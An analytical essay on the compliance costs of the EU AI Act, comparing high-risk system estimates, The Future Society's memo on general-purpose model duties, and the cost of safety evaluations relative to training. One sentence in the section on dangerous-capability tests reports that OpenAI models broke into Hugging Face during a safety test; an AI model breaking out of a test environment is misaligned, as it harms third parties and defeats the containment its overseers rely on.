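Barczentewicz and Mueller also quoted the study's caveat that companies will respond to the law, so the amount invested in high-risk AI will depend on the rules. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, quoted the same passage in a note on the impact assessment. The caveat is sound, but it doesn't imply higher compliance costs. A company that abandons a high-risk product pays nothing to comply, so the measured cost falls, and the loss to its would-be customers isn't counted. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* similarly criticises the 2021 study for counting only compliance costs and leaving out wider market effects, such as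 prices for consumers and the burden on small firms.

### The €400,000 firm

The Center's figure for small firms is better supported than its total for the economy. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added the yearly cost of €71,400 to the study's highest one-off cost for a company without a quality management system, €330,050, which gives €401,450.

He applied this sum to a business with up to 50 employees and a turnover of €10 million. The original figures described a company with 100 employees, as a Commission official told Tech Monitor. For a company with 50 employees, the study's highest first-year figure is €319,000.

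Mueller claims that compliance would take 40% of such a firm's profits, which assumes a profit margin of 10%, or €1 million a year. With the study's figure for 50 employees, the share falls to 32%. Mueller also compares a mostly one-off expense with a single year's profits. Spread over five years, even the larger company's costs come to about €137,000 a year, or 14% of the same annual profit.

The Center had the stronger argument about how many firms would face this bill. The Commission official said that a firm facing it would be a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies concerned already fell under product safety law and had a quality management system. But Renda and colleagues had written that small and medium-sized companies were less likely to have one, and that the set-up cost might deter newcomers. The official's claim is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but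 much less so for a start-up that sells recruitment software. Barczentewicz and Mueller similarly objected that the Commission had considered only existing companies.

There was also confusion about whether the €31 billion included quality management systems. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said that his figure included the cost of these systems, while Commission staff thought it would be "misleading" to count a cost that most companies had already paid. If he meant the €31 billion, his claim doesn't match the calculation, because the five requirements add up to that total without any cost for certification or quality management. The estimate was therefore too low on his own assumption of full coverage.

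### Problems on the Commission's side

The Commission called the Center's findings "flawed" and made the same point about coverage as CEPS. It also repeated its argument that ensuring robustness and accuracy is normal business practice. Mueller replied that if this were true, it would undermine the need for the law. The Commission answered that fundamental rights and safety can't depend on companies' goodwill.

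Both positions can be partly right, because companies differ. A law might cost careful companies almost nothing and careless ones a significant amount, and its benefits would also come mainly from the careless ones. But the impact assessment counted robustness as free for every company. If no company has to do anything new, the requirement can't make any product safer, so the Commission couldn't consistently set its cost at zero and still claim a benefit from it.

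In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (August 2021), Haataja and Bryson criticise both sides. They mostly explain and critique the Commission's analysis, and list topics it should cover in more detail. They argue that anyone who uses the figures has to treat the study and the impact assessment as separate sources, because the impact assessment leaves out some of the study's costs. They say the Center had apparently missed this.

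Mueller attributed the 17% rate to the Commission's impact assessment, but the Commission's own rate was only 4–5%. Applying that rate to the same €182 billion of investment, with 5% to 15% of systems covered, gives €0.4 billion to €1.4 billion over five years. This is only a rough comparison, since the Commission calculated its rate for 2025. People could therefore attribute estimates from under €1 billion to €31 billion to the Commission.

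Haataja and Bryson (2022) also thought that parts of the draft were unworkable as written. In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, they call it implausible to require datasets free of bias, and recommend that companies document best practice and proportionate effort instead. Companies could not obtain perfectly unbiased data at any cost. The study's €2,763 for training data covers checks and paperwork, so it is closer to the cost of following their recommendation than of meeting the draft literally.

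### Who had a stake

Each participant had an interest in the outcome. Tech Monitor described ITIF as "pro-industry", and The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to look up the board members of such think tanks before trusting their reports. Haataja and Bryson called the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist", whereas the Center describes ITIF as nonprofit and nonpartisan. The Commission was defending its own bill, and CEPS was defending a study that the Commission had paid for. Haataja and Bryson did not work on either estimate, but they openly supported the Act, and Haataja runs Saidot, a Finnish company that sells software for AI governance. These interests are a reason to check the calculations, which the published tables make easy.

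### How the figure is used in 2026

The €31 billion figure reappeared in March 2026 in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article in *The Parliament Magazine* by the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). Bonefeld-Dahl asks for lighter rules for companies that make machinery and medical devices. The figure appears only in the headline, which the magazine may have chosen. She repeats the figures of a 20% fall in investment and a loss of up to 40% of profits without naming the Center or mentioning the dispute. She also gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year, or about half the headline figure over five years.

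The 40% figure is now used with costs it was not calculated from. Bonefeld-Dahl applies it to a company with 50 workers that pays €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and then up to €150,000 a year. For a company with the €1 million profit that Mueller's figures imply, the initial cost would be 32% to 60% of a year's profit. The €600,000 comes from a German industry study and, judging by her footnote, includes €300,000 of yearly operating costs, although she presents all of it as an initial cost.

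State of AI, an undated website, calls the €400,000 the "most-cited figure" on the Act's costs. It credits the Center but describes the number as a re-analysis of the Commission's impact assessment, repeating the confusion between the two documents.

The €31 billion estimate covers 2021 to 2025, but no company had to comply with the high-risk rules until after that period, so the forecast is obsolete. Neither the estimate nor the study behind it included the duties on general-purpose models. In her article, Bonefeld-Dahl doesn't apply the estimate to frontier developers, but she doesn't warn readers against doing so either.

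ITIF, the Center's parent organisation, has since written about those developers. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published in September 2026, Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs, partly because they supply most of the general-purpose models used in Europe. She concentrates on fines and gives no total for compliance costs. Fines under the Act can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, but the ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3%. She also cites a count of 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the threshold for systemic risk, seven of them American and one European. An estimate for frontier models has to start from about that many developers, whereas the €31 billion estimate rests on a forecast of up to 390,000 AI units in 2025 alone.

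## The Future Society's itemised estimate for large AI models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from an AI policy organisation, was an early attempt to estimate the cost of duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission's cost model left out. It put compliance at about €0.8 million for the smallest model it considered and €1.4 million for the largest, within a range of 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment needed to build a large model. These figures cover Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which lawmakers later replaced, so they don't apply directly to Articles 53 and 55 of the final Act.

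### The negotiations over Article 28b

The memo came out in December 2023, as the Parliament, the national governments and the Commission approached their last round of talks on the AI Act. They still disagreed about whether to put binding duties on general-purpose models, and the issue almost stalled the talks, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). Germany and Italy opposed stricter rules, and France tried to block the regulation. Proposals for a compute threshold ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, and one alternative was to let companies regulate themselves. The deal of 8 December, the subject of *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, included binding duties.

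The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules than those under discussion. It recommended binding requirements for models from 10^24 operations upwards, and argued mainly that these would cost developers very little. This gave it a reason to produce a low estimate, but it published nearly all of its inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation.

It chose Article 28b because this was the heaviest set of duties on the table, and it called the result an "upper bound". The article would have required the provider of a "foundation model", the Parliament's term for a general-purpose model, to:

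- identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with the help of independent experts;
- check the training data for suitability and bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability (how well people can understand the model's workings), corrigibility (how readily they can correct it), safety and cybersecurity;
- limit and measure energy use;
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years;
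- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models that generate text or images would also have had duties on illegal content and copyright.

Of the items on the list, the memo prices only internal evaluation, external evaluation, technical documentation and quality management. The Future Society reasoned that companies already did some of the remaining work, such as fine-tuning models to filter harmful speech, which was common, and that energy-efficient hardware would save them money. Leaving out the other items amounts to giving them a business-as-usual factor of 100%. That is plausible for speech filters but less so for interpretability, because developers may not know how to make a model interpretable however much they spend.

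The Parliament's text also had no compute threshold, so it would have applied to developers of much smaller models, including open-source ones. The memo doesn't estimate those developers' costs.

### Rebuilding the 10^24 case

The smallest model in the memo took 10^24 computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the adopted law. The Future Society assumed that Article 28b would require five extra people to spend three months on internal evaluation. Three are operations and legal officers paid €200,000 a year. The other two are researchers or professional red-teamers, who try to make the model misbehave, paid €424,906 a year.

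**(3 × €200,000 + 2 × €424,906) × 3/12 = €362,453**

The memo rounds this to €362,500.

The external evaluation lasts a month and has three components:

- ten days of outside experts at $3,000 a day, or about €27,600 at the exchange rate that the memo's totals imply;
- 1.5 of the developer's own staff to support them, at €34,371 for the month;
- €30,000 for the evaluator's fees and other staff.

These costs come to about €92,000. The developer has a 10% chance of failing and needing another evaluation, which raises the expected cost by 10%, to €101,162 in the memo.

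Evaluations of this kind did not yet have a market price, and universities and nonprofits carried them out, so The Future Society based its €30,000 figure on assessment costs in other industries. Those costs ranged from €4,500 for low-voltage electrical equipment to €55,000 for construction products, with an average of €25,600 across five examples. They are a weak guide to the cost of evaluating AI models, because AI evaluators lack the kind of established standard that inspectors of electrical equipment test against.

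Documentation and quality management add €360,000, made up of €30,000 for documents and €330,000 for the management system. The total is therefore:

**€362,500 + €101,162 + €360,000 = €823,662**

The investment in the model is €60.7 million. Dividing the compliance cost by the investment gives 1.36%, but the memo divides it by the sum of the two, which gives the published 1.34%.

### How the cost grows with compute

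For larger models, The Future Society changed the length of the evaluations and the chance of failing the external one.

| | 10^24 | 10^25 | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months of internal evaluation | 3 | 4 | 4.2 | 5.33 |
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,333 | €507,500 | €644,042 |
| Months per external evaluation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of a repeat | 10% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
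| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €160,939 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Total** | **€0.82 million** | **€0.98 million** | **€1.03 million** | **€1.41 million** |
| Investment | €60.7 million | €234.5 million | €456.5 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Compliance share | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute, reasoning that more capable models are less predictable and harder to make safe. Applied strictly, this rule gives 4.4 months for GPT-4 rather than the estimate's 4.2, a difference of about €24,000. The Future Society allowed three months instead of one for the external evaluation of a 10^26 model because it thought such a powerful and poorly understood model would need more stringent tests.

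No company had trained a 10^26 model when the memo came out, so the last column was a projection. The rate of growth is also an assumption, but it has little effect on the percentage. If internal evaluation took twice as long for every tenfold increase in compute, a 10^26 model would need a full year of it, and the total would rise to €2.2 million, only 0.11% of the investment.

The percentages depend much more on the investment figures. For GPT-4, the €456.5 million consists of:

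- €289.3 million for 25,000 processors at $12,500 each;
- €124.0 million for other hardware;
- €41.4 million for staff, which is half of OpenAI's reported staff costs for 2022;
- €1.9 million for energy.

(An appendix gives the other hardware as €111.1 million, but €124.0 million is the figure that follows from the memo's own assumption that processors make up 70% of hardware costs.)

This total counts the full purchase price of the hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the GPT-4 training run itself cost $41 million, a figure that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also uses. The same compliance costs would be about 2.7% of that amount.

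The Future Society scaled hardware and energy costs in proportion to compute, but kept staff costs at €41.4 million for every model. At 10^24 operations, staff therefore account for 68% of the investment. The memo's highest compliance estimate, 1.34% of the investment, is for a company with a payroll like OpenAI's that trains a fairly small model. A small developer training the same model with a tenth of those staff costs would invest only €23.4 million, and compliance would take 3.4% of that.

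### How conservative the estimate is

The Future Society described its assumptions as conservative throughout, meaning more likely to overstate the cost than understate it. It used salaries from San Francisco, which it said were usually two to three times as high as in the EU, and based the researchers' pay on the best-paid job advertisement it found, at Anthropic. It treated the five evaluators as additional to the red-teaming staff that the companies already had. It also ignored any benefit that a developer might get from compliance, such as a better reputation or easier sales to other businesses.

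American pay is the right input for most of the firms, which weakens the point about salaries. Of the six companies the memo names with models above 10^24 operations, all but Baidu are American. The memo also leaves out the overheads that an employer pays on top of salaries.

An estimate of incremental cost should leave out existing red-teaming, but the result then depends on how much extra work the law would cause. The Future Society estimated this at five people for three months. It interviewed experts at AI companies and evaluation organisations and consulted OpenAI's published account of its GPT-4 testing, but the memo doesn't show how this evidence led to those two numbers, which determine 44% of the total at 10^24.

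Another 44% comes from documentation and quality management, and most of that money pays for work that developers of large models may not need. The memo attributes the €330,000 for quality management to the Commission's impact assessment. The figure matches the highest set-up cost in the supporting study by Renda and colleagues, which is for a medical-device company. That sum already includes the paperwork for a first product, so adding €30,000 for documentation probably counts some of the work twice. The memo also applies the whole amount to each model, although a company sets up a quality management system only once. But it leaves out the €71,400 a year that the same study allows for upkeep.

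The Future Society expected the complexity of general-purpose models to raise these costs and the looser wording of Article 28b to lower them. Without data on either effect, it treated the two as cancelling out.

The memo assumes that a developer whose model fails an external evaluation pays only for a second one, which the model always passes. Each failure is therefore very cheap, although the assumed failure rate, 90% for the largest models, looks pessimistic. The memo leaves out the cost of the work a developer has to do before the second evaluation, which includes finding out why the model failed, changing the model or its safeguards, and testing it again internally.

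The memo's evaluation costs also consist almost entirely of pay and fees. They include nothing for computing power, although testers have to run the model, often many times.

The table below changes one assumption at a time for GPT-4.

| Assumption | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As in the memo | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| The company already has a quality management system | €0.70 million | 0.15% |
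| Overheads add 30% to salaries | €1.20 million | 0.26% |
| The company repeats the internal evaluation as often as the external one | €1.41 million | 0.31% |
| Outside experts spend 100 days on each evaluation, not 10 | €1.46 million | 0.32% |
| The internal team has 50 people for a year, not 5 for 4.2 months | €15.0 million | 3.2% |

Only the last change raises the cost above half a percent of the investment. Compliance would have to cost €24 million, or 23 times the memo's figure, to reach 5%. The Future Society's conclusion that compliance is a small part of the investment therefore holds for a model that cost as much as GPT-4, even if there are large errors in the inputs.

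The conclusion is less certain for the 10^24 model. If compliance cost €3.2 million, only four times the estimate, it would equal 5% of the investment in that model. A team of 50 working for a year would raise the share to about 20%. This matters because The Future Society wanted stricter rules to begin at 10^24.

### Comparison with the adopted duties

Under the adopted Act, the provider of a 10^24 model normally has to meet only the duties in Article 53, which don't include safety evaluations or a quality management system. Of the €823,662 in the memo, only the €30,000 for documentation clearly corresponds to one of those duties. Article 53 also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, which would cost extra, and the memo has no figure for either.

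For models covered by Article 55, the table compares the memo with the Code of Practice text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Duty | What the Code requires | What the memo includes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | State-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones, before release and after important changes | Five extra staff for 4 to 5.3 months, once |
| External evaluation | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions, and free access for some after release | 10 to 30 expert days per evaluation |
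| Risk analysis | Scenarios, risk models, and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is | No separate item |
| Safety measures | Enough to make the risk acceptable | Nothing |
| Security | Protection of the model and its infrastructure, including from insiders | Nothing |
| Incident reporting | A first report within 2 to 15 days, with later updates | Nothing |
| Documents | A framework, reviewed every year, and a report on each model | €30,000, once |
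| Responsibility for risk | Named people for oversight, management, monitoring and assurance | Perhaps part of the €330,000 for quality management |

The EU could require more than Article 28b did. The article contained no duty to report serious incidents, and although it mentioned cybersecurity, the memo did not estimate what that would cost.

Evaluation is the closest match, but The Future Society imagined an official test that a model passes or fails. Under the Code, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it must justify in advance. If the risk is too high, the provider must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and repeat the risk assessment. The cost of a failure includes the safeguards and much of the internal work, as well as any delay.

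The Act doesn't require outside testers. One of its recitals, which are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, mentions independent testing only "as appropriate", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The Code goes further, but a provider can do without outside evaluators under two conditions if it explains in its report how it met them. The memo's external evaluation could therefore cost nothing for some models.

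Ten days may be too few when outsiders do take part. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that external evaluators often get limited time, information and model access, which can make their work less rigorous. It also notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The memo's ten-day allowance could match past practice and still fall short of what the AI Office eventually expects.

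The Code's obligations also continue after release, while every cost in the memo is one-off. For its most capable models, a provider has to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Each update has to contain the results of a full risk assessment, though the provider can reuse any parts that still hold. If an update took half as much internal work as the first evaluation of GPT-4, each would cost about €254,000. Three updates over two years would bring the total to €1.8 million, or 0.39% of the investment. The requirement doesn't apply if the model hasn't changed or if the provider will release a more capable one within a month, so frequent releases reduce the number of updates but add new evaluations.

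The reports require more than the word "documentation" suggests. Among other things, a provider has to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, describe how it intends the model to behave, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also has to estimate in its framework when its models will reach higher levels of risk. The memo's €30,000 figure comes from estimates for a product such as recruitment software, and would pay for one of the memo's own operations officers for less than two months.

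After a serious incident, the provider has to update its first report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem. It then has 60 days to submit a final report, and it must keep the records for at least five years. Even a provider with no incidents has to watch for them, for example by checking media reports and incident databases.

How much of this work is new depends on what companies were already doing. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety policies, compared the Code with industry practice in a talk in August 2025. He said evaluation was among the areas where companies had made the most progress, although some had released models well before publishing the results (Campos, 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*). He saw the largest change in internal governance, because few companies had separate people to manage risks, oversee that work and audit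 it. According to the AI Futures blog, which supports the Code, no company was publicly known to have done the kind of formal risk modelling the Code requires.

Security may be the most expensive omission. Campos reads the Code as requiring companies to protect against everyone, including their own employees, except states, and he doubted they would manage this by mid-2026. He pointed out that Anthropic had removed some insider threats from its security standard shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, and suspected that the work had proved harder than the company expected. If he is right, a leading developer had not yet done this work voluntarily, so at least some of its cost is additional to business as usual.

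The memo's figures are most detailed for evaluation, where companies' existing practices were the most advanced. It has no figures for security or risk modelling, where the Code adds more to what companies were already doing.

Several provisions reduce compliance costs. A provider that has shown its most capable model to be safe can do much less for smaller models with similar safeguards, so applying a flat cost per model to a whole product range overestimates the total. Small and medium-sized companies may write less detailed reports. A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. Providers can also base the required framework on a public-domain template from METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities (METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025)).

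### Estimates since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a comparable itemised estimate for the duties the EU actually adopted. The Future Society called its memo a working document that it would update, but the figures still refer to Article 28b. The Code of Practice contains no cost estimate, only an acknowledgement that assessing and mitigating systemic risks takes "significant investment of time and resources".

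Without such an estimate, writers have turned to figures for high-risk systems. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a DeepLearning.AI news article about the Code, notes that the Code doesn't address cost. It then reports a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that compliance for a high-risk system costs about $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterwards. These amounts cover a different set of duties, so they are not an estimate for general-purpose models, but they provide a rough check on the memo's borrowed €360,000. Replacing that item with the German start-up cost and one year of upkeep, about €644,000, would raise the GPT-4 total to €1.3 million, or 0.29% of the investment.

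The 2021 study's figures are still in use, even for high-risk systems. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* (2026), a study of German AI start-ups, relies on the 2021 first-year estimate for a company with 50 employees. The institute classified 25% of the start-ups as high-risk, well above the Commission's figure of 5% to 15% for AI systems, and recommended that the Commission revisit its 2021 assessment, including the compliance costs.

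## What safety evaluations cost compared with training

Running a published set of automated tests on a model once usually costs between a few dollars and $10,000, while training a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars or more. A full evaluation programme costs far more, because developers repeat the tests, pay experts to attack the model and sometimes recruit people for trials. The Future Society's estimate of about €1.0 million for GPT-4 is between 0.14% and 2.8% of the cost of training, depending on how analysts measure that cost.

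When The Future Society estimated evaluation costs in 2023, it had to rely on assumptions for nearly all of its figures. Researchers have since published the costs of many automated tests, but there is still little public data on the cost of the human work.

### Automated benchmarks

The simplest evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions that software marks. Computing is nearly the only cost of running one, and evaluators usually pay for it by the token (a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). In 2022, researchers at Stanford University tested 30 models on 42 sets of questions for a benchmark called HELM. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article that compiles the costs of many benchmarks, testing each commercial model cost between $85 and $10,926, and the whole exercise cost about $100,000.

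A short test can cost much less. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. At that price, 200 questions cost $60.

Evaluators can often cut these bills without losing much. Hugging Face describes research in which a hundredth or less of HELM's computing gave nearly the same ranking of models. This works because a ranking depends on average scores, which a small sample of questions can estimate well. A search for rare failures needs a large sample. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in every 10,000 requests, an evaluator has to send about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it happen even once:

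**1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95%**

At 30 cents each, those requests would cost $9,000. A failure ten times as rare would cost ten times as much to find.

### Long agent tasks

Some of the dangers the laws cover, such as a model breaking into a computer network, depend on what the model can do over many steps. To test this, evaluators give the model tools and a goal and let it work as an agent, sometimes for hours. Each step uses more tokens, so these tests cost more and their cost is harder to predict.

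For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt and about $4,400 per model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, and the cost of all 242 runs in its data at about $46,000, an average of $190 per run. Eight runs at that average would cost $1,520, nearly twice the median, because a few expensive runs raise the average.

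The cost data behind the $40,000 and $46,000 figures come from the same leaderboard, which had added runs in the meantime. The $46,000 is therefore not an independent reproduction of the $40,000, although Hugging Face calls it one.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation includes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 programming problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, questions that need tools and several kinds of media | $7.80 to $2,829 |
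| RE-Bench | Seven AI research tasks of up to eight hours, chips only | $140 to $840 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions of 24 hours each | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 AI research papers | About $9,500 |

The costs in the table come from Hugging Face. The ranges are wide partly because costs depend on both the model's price and its "scaffold", the software that connects the model to its tools and sets how many steps it may take. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that inconsistent accounting can further distort such comparisons. The published figures are accurate enough to show whether a test costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, but small differences between them mean little.

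The most expensive tests in the table measure a model's ability to do AI research, which matters for safety because it could speed up the development of more dangerous models. In MLE-Bench, each of the 75 competitions needs a rented chip for 24 hours, or 1,800 chip-hours in total. At $1.50 an hour, the chips cost $2,700, and tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview model add about $2,800. In PaperBench, 20 attempts at $400 each cost $8,000, and grading them with another model costs $1,320.

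These prices cover a single pass, which gives only weak evidence of whether a model has a dangerous ability. If a model can carry out an attack 10% of the time, one attempt will miss the ability 90% of the time, and eight attempts will still miss it 43% of the time. Eight passes would raise the cost of the leaderboard from $40,000 to $320,000 and the cost of PaperBench for one agent to about $76,000.

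An agent also needs enough tokens in each attempt. In March 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published results suggesting that tests with modest limits on computing understate what models can do in cyberattacks. It has since run tests with much larger budgets in several other fields and found that a fixed budget can systematically understate a model's ability. A developer that wants to find the limit of its model's ability may therefore have to keep raising the budget until scores stop improving, and it can't know in advance how much that will cost. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), benchmarks that accurately measure security skills are becoming too expensive to build because bigger tests use ever more computing.

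People also have to write the tasks and establish how well humans do on them. METR, which built RE-Bench, collected 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. At The Future Society's assumed rate of $3,000 a day for an outside expert, those attempts would cost up to $213,000, about 250 times the highest chip cost for one pass. PaperBench has 8,316 grading criteria. If each took ten minutes to write and check, they would take almost 1,400 hours in total.

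Most of the benchmarks with published costs measure useful skills rather than dangerous ones. Tests for hacking or weapons knowledge use similar software and computing, but they also need stronger isolation. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, according to Axios. The costs above don't include the secure test environments and the people to monitor them that are needed to prevent such break-ins.

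### Expert red-teaming

The cost of red-teaming is mostly the testers' pay. At $3,000 a day each, ten outside experts working for ten days would cost $300,000. A full PaperBench evaluation costs about the same as three days of one expert's time.

Developers often say that outsiders tested a model, but they rarely publish what they paid or how many days the work took, so this rate from 2023 is hard to check against recent practice.

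A low bill can be a sign of a shallow test. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. At the same rate of $3,000 per person per day, a team of five would cost $45,000 for three days and $225,000 for three working weeks. The shorter test saves $180,000 only because the team does a fifth of the work. Axios also reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits. Experts cost just as much while they wait for access, so a developer could make outside testing more productive at little cost by giving testers better access.

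### Trials with novices

Benchmarks can test a model's knowledge of biology, but they can't show whether it would help an untrained person do laboratory work. To find that out, researchers have to recruit people, give some of them access to the model and compare the results. Hong and colleagues did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

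The number of participants allows a rough calculation of what such a trial costs. Suppose, as invented figures, that each person works for 100 hours at $30 an hour:

**153 × 100 × $30 = $459,000**

The laboratory, materials, supervisors and safety checks would come on top, and could well cost more than the participants.

A more precise trial is much more expensive. To detect a difference half as large with the same confidence, researchers need about four times as many people, which in this example means 612 participants and $1.8 million in pay.

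Trials are also slow. The one by Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. A developer that releases several models a year can't run a trial for each one before release. It can run one occasionally and use cheaper tests to judge whether a new model is much more capable than the one in the trial. A trial that showed no danger gives some reassurance about weaker models, but little about stronger ones.

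### Which costs developers can share

Developers can share the cost of writing tasks, collecting human results and running novice trials. Each developer still has to pay for testing its own models, and it has to pay again when a model changes. For one benchmark, the cost per model is:

**Cost per model = S ÷ n + R × k × v**

S is the cost of building the benchmark, and n is the number of models that share it. R is the cost of one pass, k is the number of repeats, and v is the number of model versions the developer tests.

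Suppose a benchmark costs $1 million to build and is used to test 20 models, so each model's share is $50,000. If one pass costs $9,500, as with PaperBench, and the developer runs eight passes on each of five versions of its model, the runs cost another $380,000, for a total of $430,000. If the developer instead builds the same benchmark for itself and uses it on only one model, the total is $1.38 million.

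Sharing safety tests has drawbacks. A public test can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the ability it is meant to measure. A public test for dangerous skills could also give useful information to people who would misuse it. Private tests avoid both problems, but their cost is spread over fewer models.

Shared tests also have to be replaced. The Information reports that as models improve, they quickly reach the top scores on existing benchmarks, and researchers have to rush to write harder ones. The cost of building the tests, S, therefore recurs every few years or sooner.

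Sharing results could save money too. Hugging Face describes how a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist can each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, because none of them publishes records detailed enough for the others to reuse. A standard format for these records would help academics and auditors most. A developer with a new model would still have to pay for the first run, and a regulator may want someone independent to repeat it.

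### The cost of training GPT-4

Evaluation accounts for €668,000 of The Future Society's €1.0 million estimate. At the exchange rate that the memo's figures imply, that is $0.72 million of $1.11 million.

To turn either figure into a percentage, an analyst has to decide what counts as the cost of training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) offers the main alternative to The Future Society's approach. It starts with the purchase price of the chips, servers and network, and assumes that this hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out. It then counts only the value that the hardware loses during a model's training run as part of that model's training cost.

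For example, suppose that a developer buys hardware for $800 million and begins training a year later. By then the hardware is worth about $580 million. A three-month run uses up about 8% of that value, so the amortised cost is $47 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million and that its final training run cost $40 million, including energy.

Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments, abandoned attempts, fine-tuning and researchers. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised hardware cost for all of GPT-4's development at $90 million. For the four models they studied in detail, hardware made up 47–64% of total development cost, which includes staff pay and equity. On that basis, GPT-4 cost about $140 million to $190 million to develop.

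| What counts as the cost of GPT-4 | Amount | All of the memo's compliance costs | Evaluation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run, amortised | $40 million | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Final training run at cloud rental prices | About $80 million | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Hardware for all development, amortised | $90 million | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| All development, including staff | $140 million to $190 million | 0.6–0.8% | 0.4–0.5% |
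| The Future Society's investment figure | $493 million (€457 million) | 0.22% | 0.15% |
| Hardware at purchase price | $800 million | 0.14% | 0.09% |

The cloud rental figure is approximate. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave results about twice as high as their own method on average, and they consider rental prices less reliable for companies that own their chips or have private deals.

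The percentages differ by a factor of 20. The Future Society deliberately used the chips' purchase price, arguing that capital limits developers and that they often had to buy chips because cloud companies didn't have large enough clusters. This is a good argument about newcomers, which have to raise the money before they can train anything. But developers also use the chips to train and run other models, so counting their full price as a cost of GPT-4 makes compliance look cheaper than it is.

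The Future Society anticipated this objection, responding that compliance also has lasting value and that it had ignored the remaining value of both compliance and hardware. But in its own figures, the hardware cost about 400 times as much as compliance, so leaving out the hardware's remaining value changes the ratio far more than leaving out that of compliance.

Total development cost is probably the fairest figure to compare with the cost of evaluating a model. It includes staff and failed experiments, but counts hardware costs only for the time used on the model. The figure is uncertain because Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much computing went into experiments. Their range is 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run. Their figure includes some computing for evaluation, but this makes little difference when evaluation is less than 1% of the total.

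Differences in amortised training cost can also change the ratio for reasons unrelated to evaluation. Estimated by the same method, Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million to train, partly because Google makes its own chips and so gets them more cheaply. The same $1.11 million of compliance would be 3.7% of that, compared with 2.8% for GPT-4. Google would look more heavily burdened only because its training cost less.

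### The ratio for a frontier developer in 2026

Developers seldom publish the cost of training individual models, so a calculation for 2026 has to combine a trend with company accounts. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and if the trend continued for 3.8 years, the most expensive run at the start of 2027 would cost:

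**$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion**

Cottier and colleagues round this to $1 billion. If evaluation and documents still cost $1.11 million, they would come to 0.1% of that. But that would be a very small programme for a model of this kind, so a larger one, costed from the measured bills, is more informative.

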